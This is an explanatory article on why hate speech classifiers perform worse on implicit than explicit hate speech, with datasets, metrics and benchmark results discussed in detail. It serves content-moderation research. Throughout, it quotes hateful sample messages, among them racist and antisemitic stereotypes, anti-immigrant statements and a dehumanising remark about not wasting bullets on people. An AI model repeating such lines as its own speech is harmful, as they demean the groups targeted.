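# Why classifiers detect explicit hate speech more accurately than implicit hate speech

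## What separates explicit from implicit hate speech, and how does a classifier judge them?

Hate speech detection is the automatic sorting of messages into hateful and harmless ones. Researchers have treated it as a machine-learning task since the early 2010s, mostly because of the volume of messages. Yin and Zubiaga (2021) point out in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* that human moderators and user reports cannot keep pace with what people post. Classifiers, the programs that do the sorting, still catch explicit hate speech more often than implicit hate speech. Explicit hate speech is hostile in the literal meaning of its words, typically through a slur or an open insult to a group. In implicit hate speech, the reader has to infer the hostility from a stereotype, an ironic remark, a rhetorical question or a coded reference.

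What counts as hate speech depends on who is defining it. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* page describes it as communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about people because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or another part of their identity. This is a working definition, as international human rights law has no universal one. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, collected 20 definitions from research papers, platform rules, official documents and chatbots, and broke them into 14 elements. Nearly all the definitions share four elements: a form of communication, a target, some harmful content, and the group attribute that motivates the attack. A statement that hate speech can be implicit is optional, so an annotator or model working from a published definition may never learn that implicit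 cases count.

Abusive language is a wider category than hate speech. *I Feel Offended, Don't Be Abusive!* (Caselli, Basile et al., 2020) defines it as hurtful language that insults a person or group over their qualities, appearance, status, opinions or actions. Telling someone that they sing like a dying bird is abusive, but it isn't hate speech, because the insult isn't about group identity. Several of the most important datasets for studying the explicit–implicit distinction label abuse in this wider sense.

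### Literal meaning or listed words

Later datasets mostly take the distinction between explicit and implicit hate speech from Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017), who argued in *Understanding Abuse* that hate speech, cyberbullying and related kinds of abuse differ in two ways. The first is whether the abuse is directed at a particular person or entity, or at a generalized group. The second is whether it is explicit or implicit, which they compared to the distinction in linguistics between denotation (what a term literally means) and connotation (what people associate with it).

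Whether hate speech is implicit is independent of whether it addresses anyone. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) gives a mild implicit example that addresses someone directly: "Someone of your background must find this task challenging." Waseem and colleagues cite a generalized example, "most of them come north and are good at just mowing lawns", in which readers can tell only from context that "them" refers to an ethnic group.

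Researchers commonly use one of two rules to label thousands of messages as explicitly or implicitly abusive. In *Identifying Implicitly Abusive Remarks about Identity Groups using a Linguistically Informed Approach*, Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer (2022) call an abusive message implicit if it contains no word from a large lexicon of abusive words. A computer can apply that rule to any dataset in seconds. The other rule has people judge the literal meaning. Caselli and colleagues' annotators, for instance, counted any surface evidence of abuse as explicit, including profanity, imperatives, idioms and plainly negative adjectives.

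The sentence "Muslims terrorize the world daily," from the 2022 lexicon study, counts as implicit because none of its words is in the lexicon, even though it states the accusation literally. Caselli and colleagues discuss an opposite case, a tweet in which the writer misses someone and addresses them with a crude insult. A rule based on listed words would label the tweet explicit, but Caselli and colleagues' guidelines label it not abusive because it is unclear from the tweet alone whether it is banter or a threat.

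They applied both kinds of rule to the same 4,400 offensive tweets. Under a profanity-or-slur rule, 2,901 were explicit and 1,499 implicit. Under the surface-evidence rule the counts fell to 2,023 and 726, and the other 1,651 no longer counted as abusive. (Part of that shift comes from replacing "offensive" with the narrower "abusive", so it is not a clean measure of the rule alone.)

The literal-meaning definition is safer for studying whether classifiers react to words or to meaning. The lexicon definition partly determines the result in advance, because a program that matched messages against the same lexicon would catch every explicit message and miss every implicit one.

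Newer papers do not agree on how to separate explicit from implicit hate speech. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) still sorts one of its datasets by the presence of overt slurs. *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (2022) counted rude or insulting posts about the pandemic as explicit if a reader could recognise the abuse without knowing anything about COVID-19. *ParsHate* (2026), a Persian dataset, labels the hate and its target separately, so a post can be labelled as openly hostile towards a group it never names. *ImpScore* (2024) scores how implicit a text is instead of giving it a yes-or-no label.

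*An In-depth Analysis of Implicit and Subtle Hate Speech Messages* (Ocampo, Sviridova and colleagues, 2023), published with the ISHate collection, also distinguishes implicit messages from subtle ones. A message is implicit if its hateful meaning goes beyond the literal one, and subtle if its delivery is elusive, for example through a conditional, an unusual word order or a long polite preamble. A message can be either, both or neither. A slur at the end of a modest-sounding sentence about American law is explicit and subtle, while a white supremacist forum user's joke about sometimes being unable to tell North Florida from Nigeria is implicit but not subtle. Of ISHate's 11,247 hateful messages, 1,238 are implicit and only 260 are subtle.

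### The forms that implicit hate takes

The most widely used list of the forms of implicit hate speech has six classes. It comes from *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of tweets from American hate groups and their followers.

| Class | What the message does | Example | Share of 6,346 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| White grievance | Casts the majority as the real victim | "Black lives matter and white lives don't? Sounds racist." | 24.2% |
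| Incitement | Celebrates a hateful group or its power | Praise of "white brotherhood" | 20.0% |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | Ties a group to crime or other bad traits | A rhetorical question about violence among Black people in Chicago | 17.9% |
| Inferiority | Implies that one group is worth less | "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white" | 13.6% |
| Irony | Demeans through sarcasm, humour or satire | "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans" | 12.6% |
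| Threat | Proposes to remove rights or opportunities | "All immigration of non-whites should be ended" | 10.5% |

The remaining 1.2 percent fall outside the six classes. These shares reflect how the dataset was built more than how common each class is in practice, because ElSherief and colleagues added examples of the rarer classes. Before that step, irony made up about 3 percent of the implicit tweets and threats little more than 1 percent. *Cracking the Code* (2025) objects that the classes aren't based on a single criterion. That seems right, because irony is a way of saying something and a stereotype is something said, so one tweet can easily be both. ElSherief and colleagues also say that the classes can overlap.

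In *Implicitly Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021) took 2,500 abusive posts from five datasets, none containing a word from a lexicon of abusive words, and sorted them by hand according to their language. Some subtypes have recognisable wording. Euphemism often uses negation ("Liberals are not very smart"). A verb can dehumanize people, as when they "waddle" or "mushroom". A call for action may imply violence without naming it ("He should be given 5000 volts!"). Recognising jokes, sarcasm ("It's always fun watching sports with a woman in the room") and rhetorical questions also requires knowledge of the world.

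Stereotypes are a subtype of implicit hate speech that need not sound negative. "Jews are good at making money" repeats an old antisemitic idea, but replacing "Jews" with "women" removes the abuse. Wiegand and his co-authors separate out stereotypes that depict a whole group as perpetrators of crimes or other wrongs, because accusing any group of stealing or lying is hostile. They expected classifiers to detect this kind more easily.

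Sarcasm, comparisons and rhetorical questions were rarer in their counts than the examples tend to suggest. Sarcasm and comparisons made up 0.4 percent each and rhetorical questions 1.4 percent, against 15.0 percent for perpetrator claims and 12.4 percent for other stereotypes. The largest subtype, at 16.8 percent, was a catch-all for other remarks that take world knowledge and inference to understand. Jokes averaged 8.7 percent, but nearly all came from a single dataset. Almost a quarter of the posts fitted no subtype, often because the abuse depended on a link or attachment, and 14.5 percent turned out to be explicit abuse that the lexicon had missed. Irony is far more common in ISHate, at 22 percent of implicit messages, but its annotators could select several of 18 properties for one message, and its messages come from different sources.

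### From a message to a decision

Four kinds of classifier appear repeatedly in the research. They can be compared on one of ISHate's implicit messages: "Are you sure that Islam is a peaceful religion?"

A **word-list** classifier splits a message into words, reduces each to its stem, and looks the stems up in a list. It considers only whether a listed word is present. Caselli and colleagues built one from 861 terms that scored above 0.75 for offensiveness in an existing lexicon, and a single match was enough to flag a message. The question about Islam contains no word that belongs on such a list, so the classifier doesn't flag it. Adding "Islam" would flag every news report about the religion, and adding ordinary words that some communities use as code for a group would cause the same problem. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017) therefore recommends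 a short, precise list over a long one, if a list must be used at all.

**Bag of words.** Here the program learns weights from messages that people have already labelled. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, work through the simplest version. The program counts how often each word occurs in each class of training messages, and then scores a new message for every class *c*:

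score(*c*) = log P(*c*) + log P(word 1 | *c*) + log P(word 2 | *c*) + …

P(*c*) is the share of training messages in the class, and P(word | *c*) is how common the word is in that class. The program picks the class with the highest score and ignores words that did not appear in training. In a toy example, the training data is five film reviews and the test review is "predictable with no fun". The program ignores "with", which is not in the training reviews, and correctly outputs "negative" because "predictable" and "no" both occurred in negative reviews. The calculation does not take into account that "no" negates "fun".

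The model also ignores word order. "You are sure that Islam is a peaceful religion" contains the same words as the hostile question "Are you sure that Islam is a peaceful religion?", so it gets the same score, apart from any effect of the question mark. Practical systems recover a little of the order by also counting short word sequences, or n-grams. *A study of text representations in Hate Speech Detection* (Themeli et al., 2021) describes a classic set-up that gives more weight to words that are rare across the collection (TF-IDF weighting) and learns the final weights by logistic regression. Beyond the words themselves, such a model has only statistics about what they appeared with in one training set.

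BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is the standard example of a fine-tuned transformer. Its developers trained it to fill in missing words in a large body of general text. To classify a message, the program splits it into words and word fragments and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in the version that Caselli and colleagues used). Twelve layers then adjust each vector based on the others, so that "sure" in a question ends up with different numbers from "sure" in a statement. Researchers add a small classification layer on top, which converts the result into a probability for each class. They then fine-tune the whole network by training it further on labelled messages, usually for a few passes through the data.

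A classifier can therefore use word order and context within a message, as well as associations learned from general text, such as which words usually appear with "peaceful" and "religion". HateBERT, one of the models that Ocampo and colleagues tested, had extra training on more than a million posts from banned Reddit communities, which brings its associations closer to the language it has to classify. A classifier still can't use the conversation around a message, or a second meaning that a word has acquired only inside some community, unless someone supplies them.

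A **prompted large language model** needs no task-specific training. In *Revisiting Implicitly Abusive Language Detection*, Jaremko, Gromann and Wiegand (2025) put each sentence into a short prompt that asked whether it was hateful (or abusive, offensive, toxic or insulting) and allowed only "YES" or "NO" as an answer. The zero-shot version used only this prompt, while the few-shot version added ten labelled examples, half of them abusive. A script then removed punctuation from the reply and extracted the yes or no. In the rare cases without a clear answer, they used the label that model had given most often.

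According to the survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a model's decision depends on what it learned about language and social norms in pretraining. This can include the stereotype behind a remark, or the fact that 5,000 volts may kill. Melis and colleagues prompted three older open models with different definitions of hate speech, some of which added that it can be implicit and work through irony or stereotypes. Changing the definition also changed performance, though not in the same way for every model.

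### Counting the errors

Four numbers describe most of the results in this field. To define them, suppose a classifier receives 1,000 messages, of which 100 are hateful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit hate speech | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Implicit hate speech | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of truly hateful messages that the classifier flags: 70 of 100, or 0.70. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are truly hateful: 70 of 115, or 0.61. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, 45 of 900, or 5 percent. F1 combines precision and recall into their harmonic mean, for which the course slides *Text Classification* (2026) give the formula

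F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and which here comes to 0.65. It runs from 0 to 1 and stays low if either ingredient is low. Many papers report macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes.

The overall recall of 0.70 combines a recall of 0.80 on explicit hate speech with 0.30 on implicit hate speech. The difference between these two figures is one measure of the explicit–implicit gap. Precision can't be split the same way when the classifier's only labels are "hateful" and "harmless", because its 45 false alarms belong to neither kind of hate speech.

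All these figures also depend on the decision threshold, the probability above which a message gets flagged. A language model that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust, unless the developer reads off the probability of each answer. Suppose the operator of the imaginary classifier lowers the threshold, and the classifier now flags 72 explicit, 11 implicit and 120 harmless messages. Recall on implicit hate speech rises from 0.30 to 0.55, but precision falls to 0.41, so well over half of the messages that moderators receive are harmless.

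## How much less accurate are classifiers on implicit hate speech?

In studies of English, German and Bangla messages, classifiers always scored lower on implicit hate speech than on explicit hate speech, by about 0.18 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap varies partly because the tests use different labels. If a classifier must choose between "harmless", "explicit" and "implicit", labeling an implicit message "explicit" counts as an error, even though a moderator on a real platform would still have received the message. If the only labels were "hateful" and "harmless", the classifier would have labeled the message correctly.

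### Naming the kind of abuse

In 2020, Caselli and colleagues ran an early test with three labels: explicitly abusive, implicitly abusive and not abusive. They used AbuseEval, their relabelled version of the tweets from OffensEval, a 2019 competition in detecting offensive language. Following a decision tree, annotators labelled abuse that appeared only in a hashtag as explicit. They labelled a tweet as not abusive if it was a fragment with no clear target, merely quoted someone else's abuse, or was unclear without its conversation. This last rule kept the most context-dependent cases out of the implicit class.

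Three annotators labelled the same 100 tweets and all agreed on 63. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.61 and rose to 0.86 when they relabelled the tweets after a discussion. They had disagreed, among other things, about where criticism ends and implicit abuse begins. For example, only one annotator considered a sarcastic tweet about gun control abusive, and the final version of the dataset labels it abusive.

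Caselli and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT on 13,240 tweets and tested it on 860 others. They did this with both the labels from the profanity-or-slur rule and the stricter AbuseEval labels, averaging the results of five training runs for each set.

| Labels | Class | Training tweets | Test tweets | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive (profanity-or-slur rule) | Explicit | 2,901 | 154 | 0.637 ± 0.029 | 0.671 ± 0.028 |
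| Offensive (profanity-or-slur rule) | Implicit | 1,499 | 86 | 0.240 ± 0.059 | 0.225 ± 0.156 |
| Abusive (AbuseEval) | Explicit | 2,023 | 106 | 0.640 ± 0.060 | 0.509 ± 0.135 |
| Abusive (AbuseEval) | Implicit | 726 | 72 | 0.234 ± 0.086 | 0.098 ± 0.092 |

With the AbuseEval labels, BERT correctly labelled about 7 of the 72 implicit tweets in an average run. The figures after the ± sign give the spread over the five runs. For implicit tweets, the spread is nearly as large as the recall, so some runs probably found almost none of them. The exact size of the gap between explicit and implicit recall is therefore uncertain, but its direction is much more certain, because implicit recall plus its spread is 0.19, while explicit recall minus its spread is 0.37. Precision was poor too, as roughly three in four tweets that BERT labelled implicit belonged in another class. Caselli and colleagues attribute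 some of this poor performance to the small number of implicit training tweets.

An overall score can hide a gap of this size. Caselli and colleagues calculated what a perfect dictionary, with every profanity and slur in every possible spelling, would achieve on OffensEval. Its F1 on offensive tweets would be 0.783, about three points better than the competition's winner, a fine-tuned BERT, even though it would miss every single implicit tweet. (The calculation is generous to the dictionary, because it assumes no false alarms, and some harmless tweets contain profanity.)

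Ocampo and colleagues had more implicit messages when they built ISHate. They favoured sources other than keyword searches, which mostly return explicit hate speech. They combined messages from seven datasets, including posts from a white supremacist forum, YouTube comments on religion and politics, texts people had written for research on counter-speech, and sentences generated by the language model GPT-3. Annotators then relabelled the hateful messages by their literal meaning. ISHate contains 617 tweets from the implicit class of Latent Hatred, and the annotators labelled 317 of them explicit. A trained annotator took more than twice as long to label implicit and subtle messages as explicit ones.

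Ocampo and colleagues compared four classifiers. They trained them on 12,508 harmless, 7,007 explicitly hateful and 866 implicitly hateful messages, and tested them on 2,681 harmless, 1,501 explicitly hateful and 186 implicitly hateful ones. The oldest design uses the Universal Sentence Encoder to turn each message into 512 numbers and a support vector machine to draw a boundary between the classes. The other three are fine-tuned transformers, of which DeBERTa is the most recent.

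| Classifier | Explicit recall | Implicit recall | Explicit F1 | Implicit F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence encoder + support vector machine | 0.803 | 0.382 | 0.784 | 0.390 |
| BERT | 0.833 | 0.371 | 0.821 | 0.382 |
| HateBERT | 0.849 | 0.382 | 0.829 | 0.412 |
| DeBERTa | 0.880 | 0.419 | 0.851 | 0.442 |

DeBERTa performed best on both explicit and implicit hate speech, but it correctly labelled only 78 of the 186 implicit messages. The gap in recall between explicit and implicit messages was 0.42 for the support vector machine and 0.46 for DeBERTa, so the stronger model did not narrow it. HateBERT, which had extra training on Reddit posts, found only two more implicit messages than plain BERT, so that training seems to have helped very little here.

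*Overview of GermEval Task 2, 2019 Shared Task* (Struß, Siegel and colleagues, 2019) describes a subtask of a German competition in which every tweet was already known to be an insult or abuse, and the classifier had to label it explicit or implicit. The implicit class covered sarcasm, wordplay, hints at something degrading, and an inappropriately casual tone on a serious subject, such as a breezy remark that some gentleman obviously has dementia. A tweet with both kinds of offence counted as explicit. People also found the distinction hard, with kappa between pairs of annotators ranging from 0.37 to 0.60 on the first 300 tweets.

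Seven teams submitted 17 sets of answers. The training set had 1,699 explicit and 259 implicit tweets, and the test set had 798 explicit and 134 implicit. The best macro-F1 was 0.731, but no team scored above 0.539 on the implicit class. The winning accuracy was 86.8 percent, only 1.2 points higher than a program would get by always answering "explicit".

The winning team, Risch, Stoll and colleagues (2019), fine-tuned a German BERT model five times and averaged the predictions in *hpiDEDIS at GermEval 2019*. Recall was 0.92 on explicit tweets and 0.54 on implicit ones, compared with 0.91 and 0.31 for their bag-of-words baseline. Both systems were also told whether each tweet was an insult or group-directed abuse, which a real moderation system would not know.

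BERT's advantage over the baseline was therefore almost entirely on implicit tweets, unlike in ISHate, where the better models improved on both kinds. The advantage might have been larger if the German model's tokenizer hadn't turned question marks and exclamation marks into the same unknown symbol, which can't have helped it recognize rhetorical questions. But BERT labelled every implicit tweet it got wrong in this test as explicit, so the 0.54 measures how well it tells two kinds of offence apart. A filter that only looked for offensive tweets could have caught many of the implicit tweets that BERT mislabelled.

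### Flagging hate speech of either kind

Ocampo and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of how much the three-label format adds to the gap. Their best classifier on implicit messages was a HateBERT trained on extra, artificially produced examples. With three labels, its F1 was 0.827 on explicit and 0.529 on implicit hate speech. When they scored each kind against harmless messages only, as if there had been two labels, F1 rose to 0.850 and 0.670, and the gap fell from 0.30 to 0.18. Confusion between the two kinds of hate speech thus accounts for a good part of the original gap. The remaining 0.18 doesn't reflect difficulty alone, because F1 also tends to be lower for a rare class.

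This is the narrowest gap in any of these comparisons, and none of them found a reversed one.

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Tisha, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) trained six classifiers to label Bangla posts as hateful or not, using about 120,000 posts merged from existing datasets. They then tested the classifiers on about 200 new posts (70 explicit hate speech, 60 implicit and 70 harmless), mostly from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The strongest classifier, BanglaBERT, scored 88.2 percent on explicit posts and 63.4 percent on implicit ones. The weakest, a network that reads ready-made word vectors one after another, scored 75.5 and 49.4 percent. All six scored 24 to 28 percentage points lower on implicit posts than on explicit ones, even though their overall quality differed a lot.

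The consistency is impressive, but the test has only 200 posts. Classifying one more or one fewer implicit post correctly changes the score by almost two points. Fifteen of the posts are artificial, mostly rewordings that Tisha and colleagues added to get more implicit cases. They also call the same scores accuracy in one place and F1 in another.

Some posts in the implicit class are also doubtful examples of hate speech. "Nowadays everyone is a leader" is a sarcastic remark that attacks no identity group, and "This girl looks like a TV villain" insults one person. BanglaBERT gave the remark about leaders a hate score of only 0.13, which counts as a failure in this test but may well be correct. Other misses are clear. One of the simpler classifiers gave a hate score of 0.22 to a statement that a single dog would be enough for a group of people, so nobody should waste bullets on them.

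Nearly half of the posts contain emojis, which can reverse the meaning of a sentence. For example, a laughing face after "You're such a great patriot!" turns the compliment into mockery. BanglaBERT's F1 was 0.75 when Tisha and colleagues translated the emojis into Bangla words and 0.63 when they deleted them, so some apparent failures to understand implicit hostility may come from poor text preparation.

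*HatePrototypes* (2025) measures how many layers of a language model are needed to classify a message. At each layer, the method compares the message's vector with a prototype for hateful messages and another for harmless ones, and it stops once the vector is closer to one of them by a set margin. Messages from an implicit benchmark generally needed more layers than messages from an explicit one. With the OPT model, the average stopping point was around the tenth layer for both, but the method's scores levelled off at a margin of 0.125 on the implicit benchmark and only 0.05 on the explicit one. This fits the idea that the vectors for implicit messages lie closer to those for harmless ones. However, the two benchmarks differ in more than explicitness, so the result is suggestive at best.

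### A corpus built to contain implicit hate speech

Implicit messages are a small minority in AbuseEval and ISHate, but ElSherief and colleagues tried to keep explicit hate speech out of Latent Hatred. They started from the eight largest ideological clusters of American hate groups, as listed by the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation. For each cluster, they collected everything that the three accounts with the most followers posted, shared or wrote in reply between 2015 and 2017, which came to about 4.7 million tweets in total. They kept tweets that contained one of the 25 most characteristic words of an ideology. Then they discarded tweets that HateSonar, an existing classifier, classified as offensive, and any that contained a word from either of two lists of swearwords and hateful terms.

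Three crowd workers labelled each remaining tweet. All three agreed on fewer than half of the tweets, but at least two agreed on 95 percent, and the majority votes gave 933 explicit, 4,909 implicit and 13,291 harmless tweets. Trained research assistants went through the implicit tweets again and kept 4,153. ElSherief and colleagues then added the extra examples of the rarer classes to these.

The main experiment in "Latent Hatred" left out explicit hate speech and tested only whether classifiers could separate implicit hate speech from harmless tweets. It therefore has no explicit score for comparison, but it does show how well a classifier can do when implicit hate speech is the only kind it has to learn. Fine-tuned BERT had a precision of 0.721 and a recall of 0.660, for an F1 of 0.689. Adding copies of training tweets that had been translated into Russian and back raised F1 to 0.704, the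 best result. The highest F1 for a support vector machine was 0.644. BERT's recall of 0.660 is far higher than the 0.371 that the same type of model had on ISHate's implicit messages, so recall on implicit hate speech isn't always very low.

Two ready-made classifiers, which ElSherief and colleagues used without further training, did much worse. Google's Perspective API had an F1 of 0.552 and HateSonar 0.438. The published scores imply that about 36 percent of the test tweets were hateful, so flagging tweets at random would have been nearly as precise as HateSonar, whose precision was 0.399. ElSherief and colleagues point out that both classifiers were trained on explicit hate speech. HateSonar also did worse because the researchers had used it to filter the corpus, which removed the tweets it was most likely to recognise.

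The best classifier misses some of the six classes of implicit hate speech much more often than others. The middle column below, calculated from the class sizes, shows the share of each class that ElSherief and colleagues added when they enlarged the corpus.

| Class | Share of tweets added later | Share of test tweets missed |
|---|---|---|
| Incitement | 7% | 36.3% |
| White grievance | 5% | 29.6% |
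| Stereotypes and misinformation | 9% | 23.3% |
| Inferiority | 72% | 12.3% |
| Irony | 83% | 9.3% |
| Threat | 91% | 5.5% |

Irony has one of the lowest miss rates in the table, probably because of how its examples were collected rather than because it is easy to detect. To find more examples, ElSherief and colleagues used a BERT classifier to pick likely candidates from their unlabelled tweets, and took messages from two other datasets. They warned that candidates chosen by BERT may be easy for BERT to classify. Messages from elsewhere can contain dataset artifacts, patterns that predict the label only because of how someone collected the data. The three classes made up mostly of these additions (middle column) are also the three with the fewest misses. For the classes that come almost entirely from the original tweets, the classifier missed roughly a quarter to a third, and those figures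 are probably the better guide.

### What the missed messages have in common

Ocampo and colleagues looked for patterns among the 82 implicit test messages that their best classifier, a HateBERT model trained with extra examples, failed to label as implicit. A linguist had already marked every implicit message in ISHate for 18 properties. Comparing the missed messages with all the implicit messages shows which properties are associated with failure and which are just common in implicit messages.

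| Property | All implicit messages | Missed messages |
|---|---|---|
| Needs an inference | 58.9% | 53.7% |
| Depends on context | 48.6% | 41.5% |
| Conveys a sentiment | 46.0% | 40.2% |
| Exaggeration | 29.0% | 28.0% |
| Irony | 22.2% | 20.7% |
| Needs knowledge from outside the text | 15.6% | 24.4% |
| Black humour | 11.6% | 14.6% |
| Rhetorical question | 10.8% | 9.8% |
| Metaphor | 7.5% | 11.0% |

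Implicit messages that require outside knowledge are over-represented among the misses. They account for 20 of the 82 missed messages, compared with about 13 expected from their share of all implicit messages. One example compares a man to a baby monkey in a television advertisement about the rainforest. The sentence names no group, and the reader has to know the racist comparison to see who the target is. Inference and context, which Ocampo and colleagues single out, are the most common features both of the missed messages and of implicit messages overall, but they are slightly rarer among the misses. Irony and rhetorical questions aren't over-represented either.

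Seven extra messages is a small difference, and when this many properties are compared, one could easily stand out by chance. The labels also come from a single person. Still, other datasets show a similar tendency.

ElSherief and colleagues examined 100 hateful tweets that their best classifier had missed. Of these, 25 expressed hostility through how they presented a person or group, as in a headline about "three Muslims convicted" or a description of a Nazi soldier as "super cool". Nineteen depended on an unstated link between two statements ("I like him and he's white"). Seventeen used colloquial or idiomatic phrases, 15 used coded hate symbols, 15 used irony, 11 required common sense about social norms, and 7 used metaphor. Human readers would also need to know what a symbol stands for, or who the soldier fought for, to recognize such tweets as hateful.

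ElSherief and colleagues did not count the same features in the tweets that the classifier caught. They report a similar distribution in 100 harmless tweets that plain BERT wrongly flagged, so it is hard to argue that these features cause misses in particular rather than errors in general.

The Persian dataset *ParsHate* (2026) illustrates how much knowledge implicit hate speech can require. Three annotators marked the words that made each tweet hateful. Names of people, places or other entities appeared in 43 percent of the passages they marked in implicit tweets, compared with 13 percent in explicit tweets. Many of the names belonged to politicians and historical figures. Almost half of the implicit tweets relied on a cultural or historical reference. The annotators, all native speakers, agreed least about how the hostility was expressed in these tweets (kappa 0.43, compared with 0.55 for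 sarcasm and figurative language), mainly because they did not all recognise the same allusions.

ElSherief and colleagues tried to supply the background knowledge that classifiers may lack. They matched the words of each tweet to entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and in ConceptNet, a network of everyday associations, then attached the entries' vectors to BERT's representation of the tweet. F1 fell slightly, from 0.704 to 0.699 with Wikidata and 0.693 with ConceptNet. This was a crude way to add knowledge, though, because only about half of the tweets matched anything in Wikidata, and a general-purpose vector for "Islam" is the same whether a tweet praises the religion, reports on it or insinuates something about its followers.

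## How much of the gap comes from scoring and labelling?

Scoring alone could produce the narrowest gap reported so far, the 0.18 difference in F1 on ISHate, but it can't produce the widest ones. A classifier that is equally good at detecting both kinds of hate speech can still score lower on implicit messages because they are rarer, or because it also has to identify which kind it has found. Labelling mistakes and the way researchers chose the test messages can also lower the score on implicit messages.

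### Rare classes get lower F1 scores

Suppose a classifier flags 80 percent of each kind of hate speech in ISHate's test set and 5 percent of its 2,681 harmless messages.

| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful messages | 1,501 | 186 |
| Hateful messages flagged | 1,201 | 149 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 134 | 134 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| F1 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

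The same 134 false alarms lower precision far more when there are 149 correct flags than when there are 1,201. The resulting F1 scores are close to the 0.850 and 0.670 that Ocampo and colleagues reported when they scored each kind of hate speech against harmless messages only. The gap they reported is slightly smaller than the gap in this example, even though the classifier here is equally good at detecting both kinds.

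This doesn't show that their HateBERT was equally good at both. It put 279 of the harmless messages, about 10 percent, into one of the two hateful classes. If all of these false alarms counted against the implicit class, even a classifier that caught all 186 implicit messages would have an F1 of only 0.57. The reported 0.670 must therefore leave out some of them, probably the harmless messages that HateBERT labelled explicit. But an F1 gap of this size isn't evidence that HateBERT was better at one than the other, either.

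In general, precision depends on the ratio of hateful to harmless messages in the test set, while recall doesn't, as *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) explains. F1 also depends on this ratio because it is calculated partly from precision. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) shows that two classifiers can swap places in an F1 ranking when the ratio changes. Averaging over classes to get macro-F1 doesn't help because, as *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out, each class's F1 score still depends on how common that class is.

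One remedy is to recalculate precision for a common class share. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives the formula

adjusted precision = (*p*real / *p*test) × TP / [(*p*real / *p*test) × TP + ((1 − *p*real) / (1 − *p*test)) × FP]

where TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false alarms, *p*test the share of hateful messages in the test and *p*real the share that one wants to assume. In the example, implicit messages make up 6.5 percent of the implicit-or-harmless messages, and explicit ones 35.9 percent of the explicit-or-harmless messages. Setting *p*real to 35.9 percent for the implicit messages raises their precision from 0.53 to 0.90 and their F1 to 0.85, and the gap disappears.

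Comparing recall at a fixed false positive rate is simpler and fairer. When a classifier only decides between "hateful" and "harmless", its recall figures for explicit and implicit hate speech share a false positive rate, because there is only one set of harmless messages. Studies still have to report that rate, because the recall gap changes with it. In the first section's imaginary example, lowering the threshold raised the false positive rate from 5 to 13 percent and shrank the recall gap from 0.50 to 0.35.

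Recall gaps do remain in the three-label tests, at 0.42 to 0.47 on ISHate and 0.41 on AbuseEval. Those tests have a different flaw.

### Catching the hate speech but naming the wrong kind

In a three-label test, an implicit message labelled "explicit" counts as an error, and this clearly happens on ISHate. Ocampo and colleagues plotted HateBERT's vectors for the test messages in two dimensions. The explicit and harmless messages mostly fell into separate clusters, but the messages annotators had labelled implicit were scattered across both. Some of the 82 implicit messages counted as missed were therefore probably recognised as hateful but labelled "explicit", though the published precision and recall aren't enough to work out how many.

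Caselli and colleagues also trained BERT on AbuseEval with only two labels, abusive and not abusive, and it caught about 79 of the 178 abusive test tweets. With three labels, it had correctly labelled about 54 explicit and 7 implicit tweets. If the two-label version caught at least as many explicit tweets, it caught no more than 25 of the 72 implicit ones, a recall of 0.35 or below. Its recall would then still be at least 0.16 lower on implicit tweets than on explicit ones. This estimate is rough because the scores varied a lot between training runs.

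The Persian dataset *ParsHate* has a much wider gap. Its developers, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on tweets from all ten years, and the model had an F1 of 0.84 on explicit hate speech and about 0.04 on implicit hate speech. The scoring was strict and counted partly correct answers as errors. In 12 percent of the errors on implicit tweets, the model recognised the tweet as hateful but named the wrong target, and in another 5 percent it got a tweet with several targets only partly right. Counting these as caught would raise recall from about 4 percent to about 20 percent. The test set had only about 40 implicit tweets, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the model labelled roughly four in five of them harmless.

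### Test messages chosen for being hard to catch

ElSherief and colleagues had filtered out explicit hate speech with HateSonar and two word lists, and the filter worked. By their count, 3.2 percent of the hateful tweets in Latent Hatred contain a swearword, compared with 69.8 percent in the 2017 dataset by HateSonar's developers. But the filtering also means that the remaining hateful tweets are in the dataset partly because an earlier program failed to detect them.

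A filter like this can lower the scores of other classifiers too. Suppose two classifiers each catch 700 of 1,000 hateful messages, and a researcher removes the 700 that the first one caught. If the second classifier's errors were unrelated to the first one's, it would catch 210 of the remaining 300, which is still 70 percent. But classifiers trained on similar data tend to miss similar messages, so the second one might catch only 120 of the 300, and its recall would fall from 70 to 40 percent.

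The way messages are selected can also make explicit hate speech look easier to detect than it is. For OffensEval, the source of AbuseEval's tweets, the most productive search for offensive material was for messages that Twitter's own filter had already marked as unsafe. Comparing a classifier's scores on such a dataset and on Latent Hatred therefore means comparing messages a program had already caught with ones a program had missed.

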